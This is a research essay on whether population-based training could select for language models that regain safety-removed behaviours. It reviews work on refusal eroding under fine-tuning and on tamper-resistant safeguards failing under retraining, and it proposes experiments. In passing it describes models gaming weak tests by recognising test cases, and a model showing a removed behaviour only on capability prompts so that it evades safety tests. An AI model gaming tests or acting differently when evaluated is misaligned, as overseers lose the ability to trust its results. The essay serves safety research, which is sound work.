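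*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports experiments in which a model was trained on positive film reviews and the training was then reversed until the model's score matched that of the original. The model still gave the positive reviews a higher probability than the original did. In one run, the average log-probability per token was −3.000 for the original model, −2.893 after 128 steps of positive training and reversal, and −2.874 after 1,024 steps and reversal. Models with more positive training also became positive again faster.

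A pull towards pretraining cannot explain these traces by itself. They suggest that a model may return quickly to what it learned in any earlier stage, including a brief round of fine-tuning. Savings are therefore relevant to recurring objectives whether or not the old target resembles the pretraining data.

### How easily refusal returns

Safety behaviour can return just as quickly. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied models with seven or eight billion weights that had learned to refuse harmful requests but often stopped refusing after fine-tuning on harmless instructions. Ten safety examples brought the rate of unsafe answers back to zero after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. The repair mostly preserved general abilities, although one model's score on a reading test fell by more than ten percentage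 points.

Guo and colleagues also examined how strongly a Llama model favoured words of refusal or compliance after each layer. After the harmless fine-tuning, the signal for refusal still grew through the middle and late layers, but the signal for compliance rose earlier and became stronger. This is good evidence that the model had kept some of what it needed to refuse.

Two other results are less convincing than they look. Copying the final layer's activations from the model that still refused restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusal, but these activations almost directly determine the next word, so a large effect is expected. Starting each answer with an apology also reduced unsafe answers, in one case from 59.6% to 2.1%, but a refusal naturally follows an apology even in a model with little safety training.

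It is also unclear how much of the speed came from savings. Kim and Kim taught pretrained models to refuse with 256 safety examples, but fewer might have been enough. A fair comparison would give the same examples to a similar model that had never learned to refuse. Guo and colleagues note that they tested only two model families of moderate size and did not study safety training with reinforcement learning from human feedback.

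Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, also looked for preserved structure, by shifting a Llama model's weights slightly along two directions and mapping how its prediction error changed. Fine-tuning altered the pattern of curvature in this map by only 1.46% for harmful content, compared with 20.37% for general text. They conclude that fine-tuning displaces safety behaviour without erasing it. This evidence is indirect because prediction error measures how well the model predicts harmful text, not whether it refuses to write it.

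### When an apparent relapse is general drift

A removed behaviour can also become more common after further training for reasons unrelated to its removal. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) tested this with models that changed their answers to multiple-choice questions because of a hint like "I believe the answer is B". They used four methods to train models to answer the same way with and without the hint. They then fine-tuned each model, including the original, for 125 steps on harmless instructions.

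The table shows how often a wrong hint misled Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, on questions that it answered correctly without the hint.

| What the training kept the same with and without the hint | Before harmless fine-tuning | After | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 49.0% | 58.9% | 9.9 |
| Text of the answer | 11.6% | 18.5% | 6.9 |
| Internal activations | 24.1% | 33.0% | 8.9 |
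| Attention patterns | 25.7% | 36.3% | 10.6 |
| Frequency of the hinted answer | 9.1% | 19.9% | 10.8 |

Once Gupta and colleagues subtracted the increase in the original model's rate, none of the four methods showed a clear relapse on this hint in Gemma. Without that comparison, the increases would look like relapses. For example, training on internal activations had reduced the rate by 24.9 points, and harmless fine-tuning then raised it by 8.9, an apparent loss of about 36% of the improvement. But the original model's rate rose by 9.9 points, even though it had no earlier training to undo.

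The choice of scale affects this conclusion, because a rise from 10% to 20% more than doubles the odds, while a rise from 50% to 60% increases them by only half. In log-odds, the rates for the first three methods in the table rose 1.1 to 1.4 times as much as the original model's. With some methods, susceptibility to other kinds of hint also rose more than in the original model. A small relapse is therefore possible, but most of the increase on the trained hint seems to be a general effect of the fine-tuning.

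The removal had also left the underlying mechanism in use. Before the harmless fine-tuning, resetting a few attention heads (the parts of the model that pass information between words) corrected 60% to 91% of the remaining errors that hints caused in the two models tested. The same heads had carried the effect in the original models. The mechanism can therefore remain intact without a measurable relapse.

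### Recovery before the old task returns

If training tasks repeat in a fixed order, a single network can begin to recover performance on an old task before training on it again. Yang, Jones and colleagues (2024) called this anticipatory recovery in *Reawakening knowledge*. They trained language models on a list of news articles, with several updates on each article before moving to the next, then repeated the list in the same order.

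In one experiment, a model with a billion weights cycled through 100 articles. Its loss on the first article fell while it trained on that article and rose as it moved on to others, as usually happens when networks forget. But during the second cycle, the loss peaked around the 60th article and then began to fall. By the time the first article returned, the model had recovered more than half of what it had forgotten during that cycle.

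The researchers measured this with a recovery score,

(highest loss − loss just before the article returns) / (highest loss − loss just after training on it last time)

For example, if the loss is 1 after training on an article, rises to 2, then falls to 1.4 before the article returns, the score is 0.6.

The model never saw two articles together, so it could not have learned from the text which one came next. When Yang and colleagues shuffled the articles in every cycle, the effect disappeared. The effect was stronger in larger models, and it also appeared in image models and, more weakly, in language models trained from random weights.

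Fixed-order training seems to make a model's solutions for neighbouring articles more alike. Over repeated cycles, the last layer's weights followed a spiral, passing near their earlier positions once per cycle. Training on the 99th and 100th articles therefore moves the weights back towards a region that also suits the first article. Training on an article helped with the previous one nearly as much as with the next, so the model was probably not predicting the sequence.

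Yang and colleagues reproduced the effect in a toy model in which some weights adapt to each task immediately while others change slowly. The slow weights gradually arrange the tasks in a circle, so solving one task brings the fast weights closer to a solution for the next. The toy model does not explain why the effect is strongest in language models.

Anticipatory recovery could easily be mistaken for an effect of selection. If a population trained on targets A, B and C in a fixed cycle improved on A each time A was about to return, copying the best models might not be the cause. A single model on the same schedule could show the same improvement, and a random order might remove it. However, Yang and colleagues tested models on the same articles they had trained on, so it remains unclear whether a broad behaviour such as refusing harmful requests would recover in this way.

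## When would population-based training favour models that regain removed behaviours?

A single model can regain a removed behaviour quickly, so fast relearning in a population is not evidence of selection. Selection adds to the effect only if members that relearn faster are also copied more often. Xu et al., Nisioti et al. and Borghi et al. all ran population-based training, but none of them removed a behaviour and measured how long members took to regain it. We must therefore infer the answer mostly from separate results about training, copying and evolution.

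### Five conditions

Selection can favour fast relearning directly only if:

1. members of the population differ in relearning time
2. copies inherit the differences
3. training rewards the behaviour again after removing it
4. the algorithm scores members while some of them are still relearning
5. the algorithm replaces slower members before they catch up.

Members that went through safety training at different learning rates would presumably differ in how long they take to relearn removed behaviours. In the grammar experiments of Luo and colleagues, relearning took longer after longer fine-tuning, and the learning rate affected how long the old representations lasted.

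Reinforcement learning could make the differences much larger, because it can only reward what a model does. The puzzle experiment by Xu and colleagues began with about 320 answers per training iteration. At that rate, a model that shows a removed behaviour in one answer in 1,000 would show it about once every three iterations. A model that shows it in one answer in a million would take about 3,000 iterations, roughly ten times the length of the run. Both models would probably pass a safety test with a few hundred questions.

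Some inherited settings, such as weight decay, probably matter very little. Luo and colleagues found that strong weight decay wears away representations over about 1/(ηλ) steps, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay strength. Xu and colleagues started with η = 0.00005 and λ = 0.01, which gives two million steps, but each learner made only a few thousand updates.

A copy starts with the same weights as its parent, so it initially relearns removed behaviours just as quickly. But it then goes through more training, including the next round of safety training, and selection can favour fast relearning only if the copy keeps its advantage after that. The advantage could plausibly persist, since representations can outlast the behaviour they support by orders of magnitude, but this is untested.

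Developers would not normally reward a behaviour they had removed, but a faulty capability score can do so by accident. Xu and colleagues found that about half the boards in one set of sliding-tile puzzles had no solution because of errors in the puzzle generator, so a model could earn about half the marks by always answering "no solution". They replaced the boards, but if earlier fine-tuning had taught a model not to give up like this, training on the faulty puzzles would have rewarded the old behaviour.

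### The timing of the scores

Suppose the objective changes every 1,000 steps, and the current phase rewards a behaviour that the previous phase removed. Member A needs 100 steps to regain it and member B needs 300. For simplicity, each member's score rises in a straight line from 0 to 90 as it relearns the behaviour, then stays at 90.

| Step in the phase | Score of A | Score of B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
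| 50 | 45 | 15 | 30 |
| 100 | 90 | 30 | 60 |
| 200 | 90 | 60 | 30 |
| 300 | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 90 | 90 | 0 |

If the two members are compared at step 200, B would copy A under the rule used by Xu and colleagues, because the 30-point gap exceeds both 5% of the best score (4.5) and the standard deviation of the two scores (15). At step 1,000 the scores are equal, so B survives and A gains nothing from having relearned first.

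A score averaged over the whole phase would also separate A (85.5) from B (76.5), even if the algorithm compared members only at the end. Nisioti and colleagues also reported cumulative performance during each task, which reflects how quickly a network recovers after a change. Selecting on this measure would reward fast recovery.

Comparisons can be frequent enough. In the puzzle experiment, Xu and colleagues typically scored each learner every two training iterations, which is about 20 weight updates at the initial settings. At that rate, A and B would each be scored about 14 times before the gap between them became too small for B to copy A.

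However, early scores can be unreliable. Borghi and colleagues found that longer evaluation windows gave steadier scores and faster convergence when a population learned to balance a pole. A developer who lengthened the window for this reason could also weaken selection for fast relearning. In the example, the gap falls from 30 points when measured at step 200 to 9 points when averaged over the full phase.

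### The breeder's equation

Animal and plant breeders use a simple equation to predict how much a trait will change after one round of selection:

R = h²S

S is the selection differential, the difference in the trait's average between the chosen parents and the whole population. h² is the heritability, the share of the variation in the trait that offspring inherit. R is the response, the change in the population's average.

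For example, suppose a population's relearning times average 200 steps. Inherited differences have a standard deviation of 60 steps, and chance differences, such as those from the order of training examples, have a standard deviation of 30 steps. The heritability is then 60²/(60² + 30²) = 0.8. If the parents are 0.6 standard deviations faster than average, S is about −40 steps and R is about −32, so the next generation's average falls to about 168 steps.

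Repeated copying might reduce the inherited differences to 6 steps without affecting the chance ones:

| | Varied population | Near-copies |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited differences (standard deviation) | 60 steps | 6 steps |
| Chance differences (standard deviation) | 30 steps | 30 steps |
| Heritability | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| Selection differential | −40 steps | −18 steps |
| Response | −32 steps | −0.7 steps |

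A population of near-copies hardly responds because its fastest members are only a little faster than the rest, and mostly by luck.

Population-based training makes members more alike. When Xu and colleagues trained a nine-billion-parameter model on a mixture of tasks, the standard deviation of the final scores was 0.6 percentage points across the population and 3.4 across independent learners, so the variance was about 32 times smaller in the population. In Nisioti and colleagues' experiments, the members became nearly identical within a few tasks.

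But learners with equal scores may still take different amounts of time to relearn, and changing their settings creates new variation. The eight learners in the puzzle experiment tried 205 different configurations and copied one another 82 times.

S depends on when the algorithm scores the members. If it compares them only after all of them have relearned, the chosen parents are on average no faster at relearning than the rest. S is then zero, and so is the response, however heritable relearning time may be. The equation is only a rough guide for a population of eight, where chance has a large effect.

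### Constant penalties

If every phase penalises the behaviour, regaining it never raises a score. Selection removes members that show the behaviour. How fast the others could relearn it has little effect on selection, since they all get the same safety score.

*SafeEvolve* (Mao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that applies this kind of selection to an AI agent's safety instructions and written procedures, but not to the model's weights. The system changes one part of the text at a time and tests the old and new versions on the same tasks. It keeps a change only if the average reward rises by a set margin and neither safety nor ordinary performance gets worse. Together with further training of the model, this raised a small Qwen model's refusal rate from 29% to 84% on a test of harmful requests.

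When selection acts on weights, a constant penalty on a removed behaviour could even work against models that relearn it quickly. Training on other tasks sometimes brings a removed behaviour back, and the models closest to relapse would presumably be penalised first. This resembles selection for mutational robustness, which is weak unless harmful mutations are common. If relapses are rare, selection against fast relearning should be weak too.

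### Objectives that are always new

If objectives never return, there is no reason for selection to favour models that regain a particular behaviour. It could still favour plasticity, which speeds up all learning, including relearning.

Networks can differ greatly in plasticity, the ability to keep learning, so selection might favour those that retain more of it. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) reports that a simple network's training accuracy on a benchmark of handwritten digits fell from 100% to the level of random guessing after 50 abrupt changes of task. Gradual changes largely preserved the ability to learn. Members of a population that happened to lose less plasticity would score better on later tasks and be copied more often, but this advantage would be smaller if the tasks changed gradually.

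An objective that looks new can still reward an old behaviour. For example, a model might learn to pass programming tests by writing code that recognises the test cases, and safety training might then remove this habit. If the next objective is a different set of programming problems with equally weak tests, it rewards the same cheating again and so counts as a recurring objective.

### Alternating capability and safety objectives

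Selection is most likely to favour fast relearning if capability and safety phases alternate and the capability phases reward the behaviour that the safety phases remove. A capability phase of ordinary mathematics problems, for instance, does not reward a model for complying with harmful requests.

Under favourable assumptions, a model that relearns removed behaviours quickly could soon take over the population. Suppose that one of eight members relearns faster than the others and its copies relearn just as fast. Once in every capability phase, while the others are still relearning, the two lowest scorers each copy a random member of the top three. If the safety phases do not disturb the lineages, the fast lineage takes over after about five capability phases on average. In practice, the takeover would probably take longer, because scores are noisy and some copies would lose the advantage.

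The safety phases also reward members that lose the behaviour quickly. The population would therefore probably switch easily in both directions, with the old behaviour suppressed but not erased. Alternating between two environments had a similar effect on Kumawat and colleagues' digital organisms, and it worked better with 30 generations between switches than with three. Phases for models would presumably also need a suitable length, because members might never lose the behaviour if the phases were very short, and its representations could fade if they were very long.

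Alternation could also favour models that do not need to relearn the behaviour. If capability and safety tests use recognisably different prompts, a model might show the behaviour only on the capability prompts. It would score well from the first step of every phase and outcompete even the models that relearn fastest. This would be a different safety problem from fast relearning, and at least as serious.

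An archive of saved models, like the one Xu and colleagues used, could have the same effect. At the start of a capability phase, all current models might score low, so a weak learner could copy a better model saved during the previous capability phase. That model would already have the behaviour, so relearning it quickly would bring no advantage.

### Selection on capability after safety training

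Developers might instead finish safety training and then select models on capability alone. If the capability score never rewards the removed behaviour, selection does not directly favour regaining it. Selection could still shorten relearning times by keeping the models that safety training changed least.

Suppose that models P and Q both refuse 98% of harmful requests. Safety training changed Q more than P and reduced Q's general ability somewhat, so P scores 72 on a capability test and Q scores 68. P would relearn the removed behaviour in 100 steps and Q in 300. The 4-point gap is more than 5% of P's score, so population-based training replaces Q with a copy of P. The average relearning time falls from 200 steps to 100, although neither model has relearned the behaviour.

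Population-based training would favour models that quickly regain removed behaviours only if safety training changes some models more than others, larger changes reduce capability more, and models that are changed less relearn the removed behaviours faster.

The evidence on relearning times is fairly good. Luo and colleagues found that suppressing a behaviour required only a small change to the weights, and that relearning was fastest after the briefest fine-tuning. They did not measure relearning times when they held the weights close to their pretrained values, which would have been a more direct test.

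Evidence on whether safety training reduces capability is mixed. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (Liu, Fu and Ho, 2026) trained three small models to reason better and compared two ways of preserving their refusals. Penalising unsafe answers reduced the gain in capability, but limiting how much the internal features most responsible for refusal could change did not. In Mao and colleagues' experiments, the Qwen model completed slightly more ordinary tasks after safety training (61.9% compared with 59.8%). If safety training does not reduce capability, selection on capability gives P no advantage.

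The indirect route also needs the population to exist during safety training. Xu and colleagues started all eight learners from the same model. If developers do the same with a safety-trained model, every member begins with the same relearning time, and later differences must come from capability training. The route is more plausible if each member is safety-trained separately, with its own settings.

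### Losing safety and relearning faster

Each of Liu and colleagues' runs trained one model by gradient descent, with no population and no copying, although they call this training "evolution". Without protection, the three models' refusal rates on harmful requests fell from 96–99% to about 70–75% in 500 steps, with 15 to 20 percentage points of the drop in the first 200.

These results show that capability training can bring back a removed behaviour without deliberately rewarding it, but not that capability training makes models relearn the behaviour faster. Suppose a researcher measures relearning time as the number of training steps until a model complies with 30% of harmful requests. A model that refuses only 70% has already reached this level, so its relearning time is zero, while a model that refuses 99% might need 100 steps. This difference may come only from the models' starting points,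 because after another round of the same safety training the first model might need just as long as the second.

Selection could make this loss of safety worse. If the learners that gained the most capability also lost the most refusal, copying them would spread the loss through the population. In the runs by Liu and colleagues, capability rose while refusal fell, but this was a trend within each run. It does not show that the most capable members of a population would also be the least safe.

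### Comparison with the bacteria

The experiment by Barnett and colleagues met all five conditions, largely by design. Population-based training resembles this experiment in some ways but lacks several of the features that made selection for switching strong.

| | Bacterial experiment | Population-based training |
|---|---|---|
| Start of a phase | One colony without the required trait | Models that may still show some of the behaviour |
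| Condition for survival | Produce the trait before a deadline | Score close enough to the best |
| Source of change | Random mutations among billions of cells | Mostly gradient descent on one set of weights |
| Replacement | Random survivors replace lineages that failed | Strong models replace weak ones |
| Number of lineages | Eight per population | Eight in the main experiments of Xu and colleagues |
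| Changes of objective | 80 in the longest-lasting population | None for Xu and colleagues, 19 for Nisioti and colleagues |

The deadline is probably the most important difference. A slow bacterial lineage died, but a slow model can catch up if the comparison comes late enough, as B does by step 1,000. Scoring A and B at step 200 is like the follow-up experiment, where a 24-hour deadline favoured the fastest switchers.

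Whether fast relearners survive also depends on the replacement rule. Bacterial lineages that met the deadline did not compete on how well they grew. Population-based training keeps copying the highest scorers, which can eliminate a fast relearner during a phase when relearning quickly gives no advantage.

In other respects, models could evolve the ability more easily than the bacteria did. The bacteria had to find each step towards the switch by random mutation, whereas gradient descent can move a model directly towards the behaviour. Selection by numerical score can also favour a model that relearns only slightly faster, while the bacterial lineages either passed or failed.

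The bacteria with the switch mainly became better at losing cellulose production, not at regaining it. If the same happened with models, alternating objectives might mainly produce models that quickly learn to refuse.

### How strong is the case?

The hypothesis has a good deal in its favour. It requires only that models inherit differences in relearning time and that their scores reflect those differences. Logic circuits, digital organisms and bacteria have all evolved to return quickly to old solutions when old conditions kept recurring. Ordinary safety tests would do little to prevent this in models, because they measure only current behaviour. The indirect route could favour models that relearn quickly even if the removed behaviour never became useful again.

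Strong evidence for second-order selection is scarce, however, even in biology. Andreas Wagner (2022) wrote that there was still little experimental evidence that natural selection had shaped evolvability, though the experiment by Barnett and colleagues has since added some. Repeatedly learning and losing a behaviour could also shorten every model's relearning time without any selection. And copying makes members of the population more alike, which leaves less variation for selection to act on.

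Selection may have less effect when models relearn quickly. If one member regained a behaviour in 5 updates and another in 15, a test every 20 updates would not show which was faster. Selection would have more effect on behaviours that take hundreds of updates to return, such as those suppressed so deeply that they rarely appear for reinforcement learning to reward.

Population-based training as Xu and colleagues used it is less likely to favour models that regain removed behaviours, because all the learners started from one model and had one fixed objective. If a developer instead trained a varied population in phases with alternating objectives and compared its members early in each phase, that would remove most of these obstacles, and it would be reasonable to predict selection for fast relearning.

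## How could the effect be measured, and how could training select against it?

No experiment appears to have measured relearning time in populations of models shaped by selection. The nearest results come from populations returned to an old task. In *Lifelong Evolution of Swarms* (2025), a simulated robot swarm evolved for 200 generations to collect red boxes, then for 200 to collect green ones. When the target switched back to red, the swarm regained its earlier performance within 50 generations. However, it had also learned the green task in less than half the time it first took to learn the red one, so its quick recovery could reflect general skill at collecting boxes as well as memory. Single networks also relearn quickly without selection. An experiment on language models would need comparisons that separate these explanations.

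### A behaviour to teach and remove

The behaviour can be harmless, like the language and the code-formatting styles that Luo and colleagues removed in separate experiments. But this experiment needs some models that never had the behaviour, and pretrained models usually know languages and formatting styles already. An invented writing style would solve this problem. It could have perhaps ten arbitrary rules, such as writing dates in an unusual order and ending every list with the same word.

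A short program could check the rules, so researchers could reward or penalise the style automatically. A style with ten rules should also take longer to relearn than a style with one, so the models are less likely to finish relearning before the next comparison. A positive result would show that the effect is possible, but not that it is equally strong for refusing harmful requests.

### Schedules and replacement rules

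Every model first learns the style, here called style A, and then loses it through training on plain answers. Each model should go through this removal separately, with its own settings, so that relearning times vary. The models then train on puzzles under one of three schedules:

- **Fixed:** every phase rewards correct answers in plain style.
- **Recurring:** phases alternate between plain style and style A.
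- **Novel:** phases alternate between plain style and a new invented style that never returns.

Under each schedule, the researchers train some groups of eight models with ordinary population-based training and others as eight independent runs. They match each group in a third set to a population-based group and make copies at the same times, but choose at random which model is copied and which it replaces.

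The random groups are needed because copying makes models more alike and usually comes with altered settings, even when the models to copy are chosen at random. *Directed evolution effectively selects for DNA based physical reservoir computing networks* (2025) made a similar comparison between selection and random selection, in populations of 300 simulated networks. Selection on a sequence of tasks produced a much larger share of networks that did well on several tasks than random selection did.

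All groups should use equal computing power. Xu and colleagues gave their eight learners and eight independent runs four GPUs each for 66 hours, or 2,112 GPU-hours per group. Each model should also make the same number of updates, because in experiments by Nisioti and colleagues, much of the apparent benefit of a population came from each learner making fewer updates. Cutting a single learner's learning rate to a tenth had a similar effect.

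Experiments should also vary the length of the phases, because an experiment with only one length could miss an effect that appears at another. When targets alternated very rapidly in simulations by Kouvaris and colleagues, the gene networks settled on a single pattern that matched none of them. When the targets alternated much more slowly, the networks retained some of them but not all.

### The relearning test

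After the last phase, the researchers copy every model and give all the copies the same removal training, with the same examples and number of updates. The removal method has to be the same because it can greatly affect how much a model recovers. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) compared models that had learned to withhold information with models trained to unlearn it. After a few steps of retraining on similarly worded text, the first group recovered almost completely, while the second recovered less.

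The researchers then check that the style is gone, using prompts from every kind of phase. A model that still uses style A on prompts where that style used to be rewarded has learned when to show it, and its relearning time would be meaningless.

Next, they retrain every copy on style A and record the first update at which half of its answers follow the rules. All copies should use the same learning rate and start without their inherited optimiser state, so that only their weights differ. A second test with the inherited settings would show whether those settings also speed up relearning. If a model has not relearned style A after 1,000 updates, the researchers should record its time as "more than 1,000", since leaving it out would make its group look faster.

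Two other measurements help to interpret the result. To show how long style A takes to learn from scratch, a model that never had it goes through the same removal and retraining. Every group also trains fresh copies on an unrelated style B of similar difficulty. If a population learns both styles faster, it has probably become more plastic. The researchers should swap the roles of A and B in half the groups, in case one style is easier to learn.

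Gupta and colleagues' work on misleading hints suggests some precautions. They wrote down their predictions before each experiment, in a file they could only add to, and reported the predictions that failed. They also found that the answer implied by a model's first token differed from its full answer on up to a fifth of prompts. When they merged separately stored weight changes into the main weights at reduced numerical precision, the results of 48 of 51 trained models changed by more than a tolerance set in advance. Researchers testing for relearning should therefore score complete answers and store all models in the same way.

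### Why each population counts only once

Eight models from one population are not eight independent results, because most of them may descend from a single recent ancestor. If that ancestor happened to relearn quickly, all eight probably will. Statisticians estimate the number of independent observations in such data as

nk / (1 + (k − 1)r)

where n is the number of populations, k the number of models in each, and r the correlation between models from the same population. If r is 0.9, one population of eight provides about 1.1 independent observations, and five populations provide about 5.5, not 40.

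The simplest solution is to average the relearning times within each population and compare the averages. Suppose there are three selected populations and three random ones, and every selected population relearns faster than every random one. If selection had no effect, this would happen by chance once in 20 experiments. With four of each, it would happen once in 70.

Running four groups for every combination of schedule and replacement rule would require 36 groups, or about 76,000 GPU-hours at the scale used by Xu and colleagues. Comparing selected and random populations under the recurring schedule alone would take about 17,000 GPU-hours. Starting with much smaller models would be sensible.

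A small pilot could also test whether copies inherit fast relearning. The researchers would measure a parent's relearning time, put its copy through another full cycle of phases, and then measure the copy's relearning time. If parents that relearn 40 updates faster than average have copies that relearn only 2 updates faster, selection would have very little effect on relearning speed, and the larger experiment may not be worth running.

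### What the results would mean

The table shows four invented results under the recurring schedule. Each cell lists the number of updates needed to regain style A, then the number needed to learn style B.

| Explanation | Independent runs | Random replacement | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population has no effect | 100 / 1,000 | 100 / 1,000 | 100 / 1,000 |
| Copying or altered settings | 100 / 1,000 | 70 / 1,000 | 70 / 1,000 |
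| Selection for plasticity | 100 / 1,000 | 100 / 1,000 | 60 / 600 |
| Selection for regaining style A | 100 / 1,000 | 100 / 1,000 | 60 / 1,000 |

Only the last result supports the hypothesis that selection favours models that regain a particular behaviour. If it does, the difference between selected and random populations should be much smaller under the novel schedule, which never rewards style A again.

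In the first result, independent runs might still regain style A faster under the recurring schedule than under the fixed one. Repeated practice would explain this without any selection. Comparing groups on the same schedule is therefore safer than comparing, for example, a selected population on the recurring schedule with independent runs on the fixed one.

Selected populations might also regain style A faster under the fixed schedule, although nothing in that schedule rewards it. This would suggest that selection had kept the models that the original removal changed least. If the selected populations were slower than the random ones, selection might have favoured models that overwrite old behaviours more thoroughly.

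### Relearning time as part of fitness

If selection can shorten relearning times, it should also be able to lengthen them. One proposal is to add relearning time to the fitness score:

F = S + λ log₂(T/100)

Here S is the model's ordinary score, T is the number of updates it needs to regain the removed behaviour, and λ determines how much relearning time matters. In the earlier example, ordinary selection favoured model P, which scored 72 and relearned the behaviour in 100 updates, over model Q, which scored 68 and took 300 updates. With λ = 3, P's fitness is still 72 but Q's is about 72.8, so selection now favours Q.

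FIRE PBT already trains copies of models to see how fast they improve. The proposed method would train copies on a removed behaviour and favour the models whose copies regain it slowly. Developers would then discard the copies, so the population would never be retrained on the behaviour.

The tests would require a lot of extra training. Xu and colleagues' learners made about 20 updates between scores, so a 200-update relearning test at every score would take about ten times as many updates as training the learners did. Testing only the two models in each of the 82 replacements would take about 33,000 updates, roughly as many as all eight learners made in total. Shorter tests would need less training, but they could miss a model that resists the first few updates and then relearns quickly.

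A more serious problem is that the easiest way to resist relearning may be to become bad at learning anything. Model R might take 300 updates to regain the removed behaviour and 3,000 to learn a useful new task, while P takes 100 and 1,000. The formula would reward R for learning everything more slowly. Developers could replace T/100 with the relearning time divided by the new-task time, which is 0.1 for both models, but this would require a second test on every model.

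The extra term also works only if the members already differ in relearning time. Training resistance directly with gradient descent avoids this limitation.

### Training a model to resist retraining

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, proposed training models so that adapting them to a harmful task would be no easier than starting from scratch. They expressed the computing advantage of a pretrained model as

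C(random network, p) − C(pretrained model, p)

where C is the cost of reaching performance p. If a random network needs 2,000 updates and the pretrained model needs 100, the advantage is 1,900 updates, and the aim is to reduce it to zero.

One method uses meta-learning to make a model harder to fine-tune on a chosen task, the opposite of MAML's aim. An inner loop fine-tunes a copy of the model on the task to be blocked. An outer loop then changes the original model's weights so that this fine-tuning would work less well, while preserving performance on a desired task.

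Henderson and colleagues tested this on a very small language model that read short biographies. They wanted it to identify people's professions but not their gender. After the training, it learned to identify gender no better than a random network did from the same number of examples. A simpler method without the inner loop did not have this effect. Simulating 16 steps of fine-tuning was enough to make the model resist up to 1,000 real steps. However, they measured how much data the model needed to learn gender, not how much computation, and left it to future work to test whether resistant models could still learn a wide range of useful tasks.

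Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, applied a similar idea to a model with eight billion weights. To block hazardous knowledge, they made 750 outer updates and simulated fine-tuning runs of 64 steps. Without shortcuts, simulating even one run per update would take 48,000 fine-tuning steps in total.

The protection worked well for knowledge but only modestly for refusal. After various kinds of retraining, the protected model averaged 35% on a set of biosecurity questions, compared with 70.5% for the unprotected model and 25% for guessing. When the researchers protected refusal instead, harmful requests still succeeded 63.9% of the time after retraining, compared with 72.5% for a model with ordinary refusal training.

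The protection against hazardous knowledge also reduced accuracy on unrelated subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points. It was less reliable against some kinds of retraining that the simulations had not included. With an earlier version of the training goal, simulated fine-tuning failed in its first few steps but soon recovered. A fitness score that used a short relearning test could likewise select for models that resist relearning only at first.

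### How resistant models have fared since

Independent tests of resistance methods have mostly been discouraging. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) reports that Xiangyu Qi and colleagues (2025) re-examined two of these methods, including the one by Tamirisa and colleagues. They found that changes as small as a different random seed or different training software could overturn the original conclusions.

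Zloczower and colleagues then tested the effect of longer retraining. They applied six protection methods to four models and retrained each at three learning rates. In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at the start, with an average increase of 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1. The smallest increase was only 0.022, so finding an increase in every run is a weak test on its own. But on one Llama model at the highest learning rate, all six protected versions ended within 0.013 of the unprotected one.

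The one clear exception was a method called VAA, which kept the Zephyr model below 0.07 throughout. However, this version started with much lower general ability than the unprotected one (0.425 compared with 0.664). Each run used a single random seed, so small differences between methods may not be reliable.

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) varied the kind of retraining instead. They tested 21 openly available models, five of which had extra protection, and searched for the retraining settings that made each one most harmful without reducing its general ability by more than 10%. Every model reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 out of 1. Tamirisa and colleagues' protection method lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the protected model scored about 0.18 on a general knowledge test, down from 0.45 for the original. Part of that loss came from answers in the wrong format.

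Hossain and colleagues also tuned two methods against a deliberately weak form of retraining. In the best case, tuning reduced a Qwen model's harmfulness after this retraining from 0.56 to 0.07. After stronger retraining, harmfulness still reached at least 0.82 with every version of both methods. This is good evidence that resistance can depend heavily on the retraining used to develop it. A population selected for long relearning times could overfit in the same way, so developers should keep some kinds of retraining out of the fitness score and use them only for a final test.

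Such tests are still uncommon. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-oss seems to be the only frontier open-weight model whose developers have reported testing it with adversarial fine-tuning before release.

Keeping a removed behaviour from returning is easier for a developer who keeps the model's weights private. Anyone with published weights can keep retraining until the protection fails, but a private developer mainly needs the behaviour to stay away during its own later training, and it controls the length and settings of that training. Even delaying relearning could therefore be useful. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) reports that a different way of constructing the answers used in safety training consistently helped models keep their safety behaviour through continued fine-tuning. Developers could test such methods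 in population-based training by checking whether they also lengthen relearning times, and whether the models still learn new tasks as quickly.
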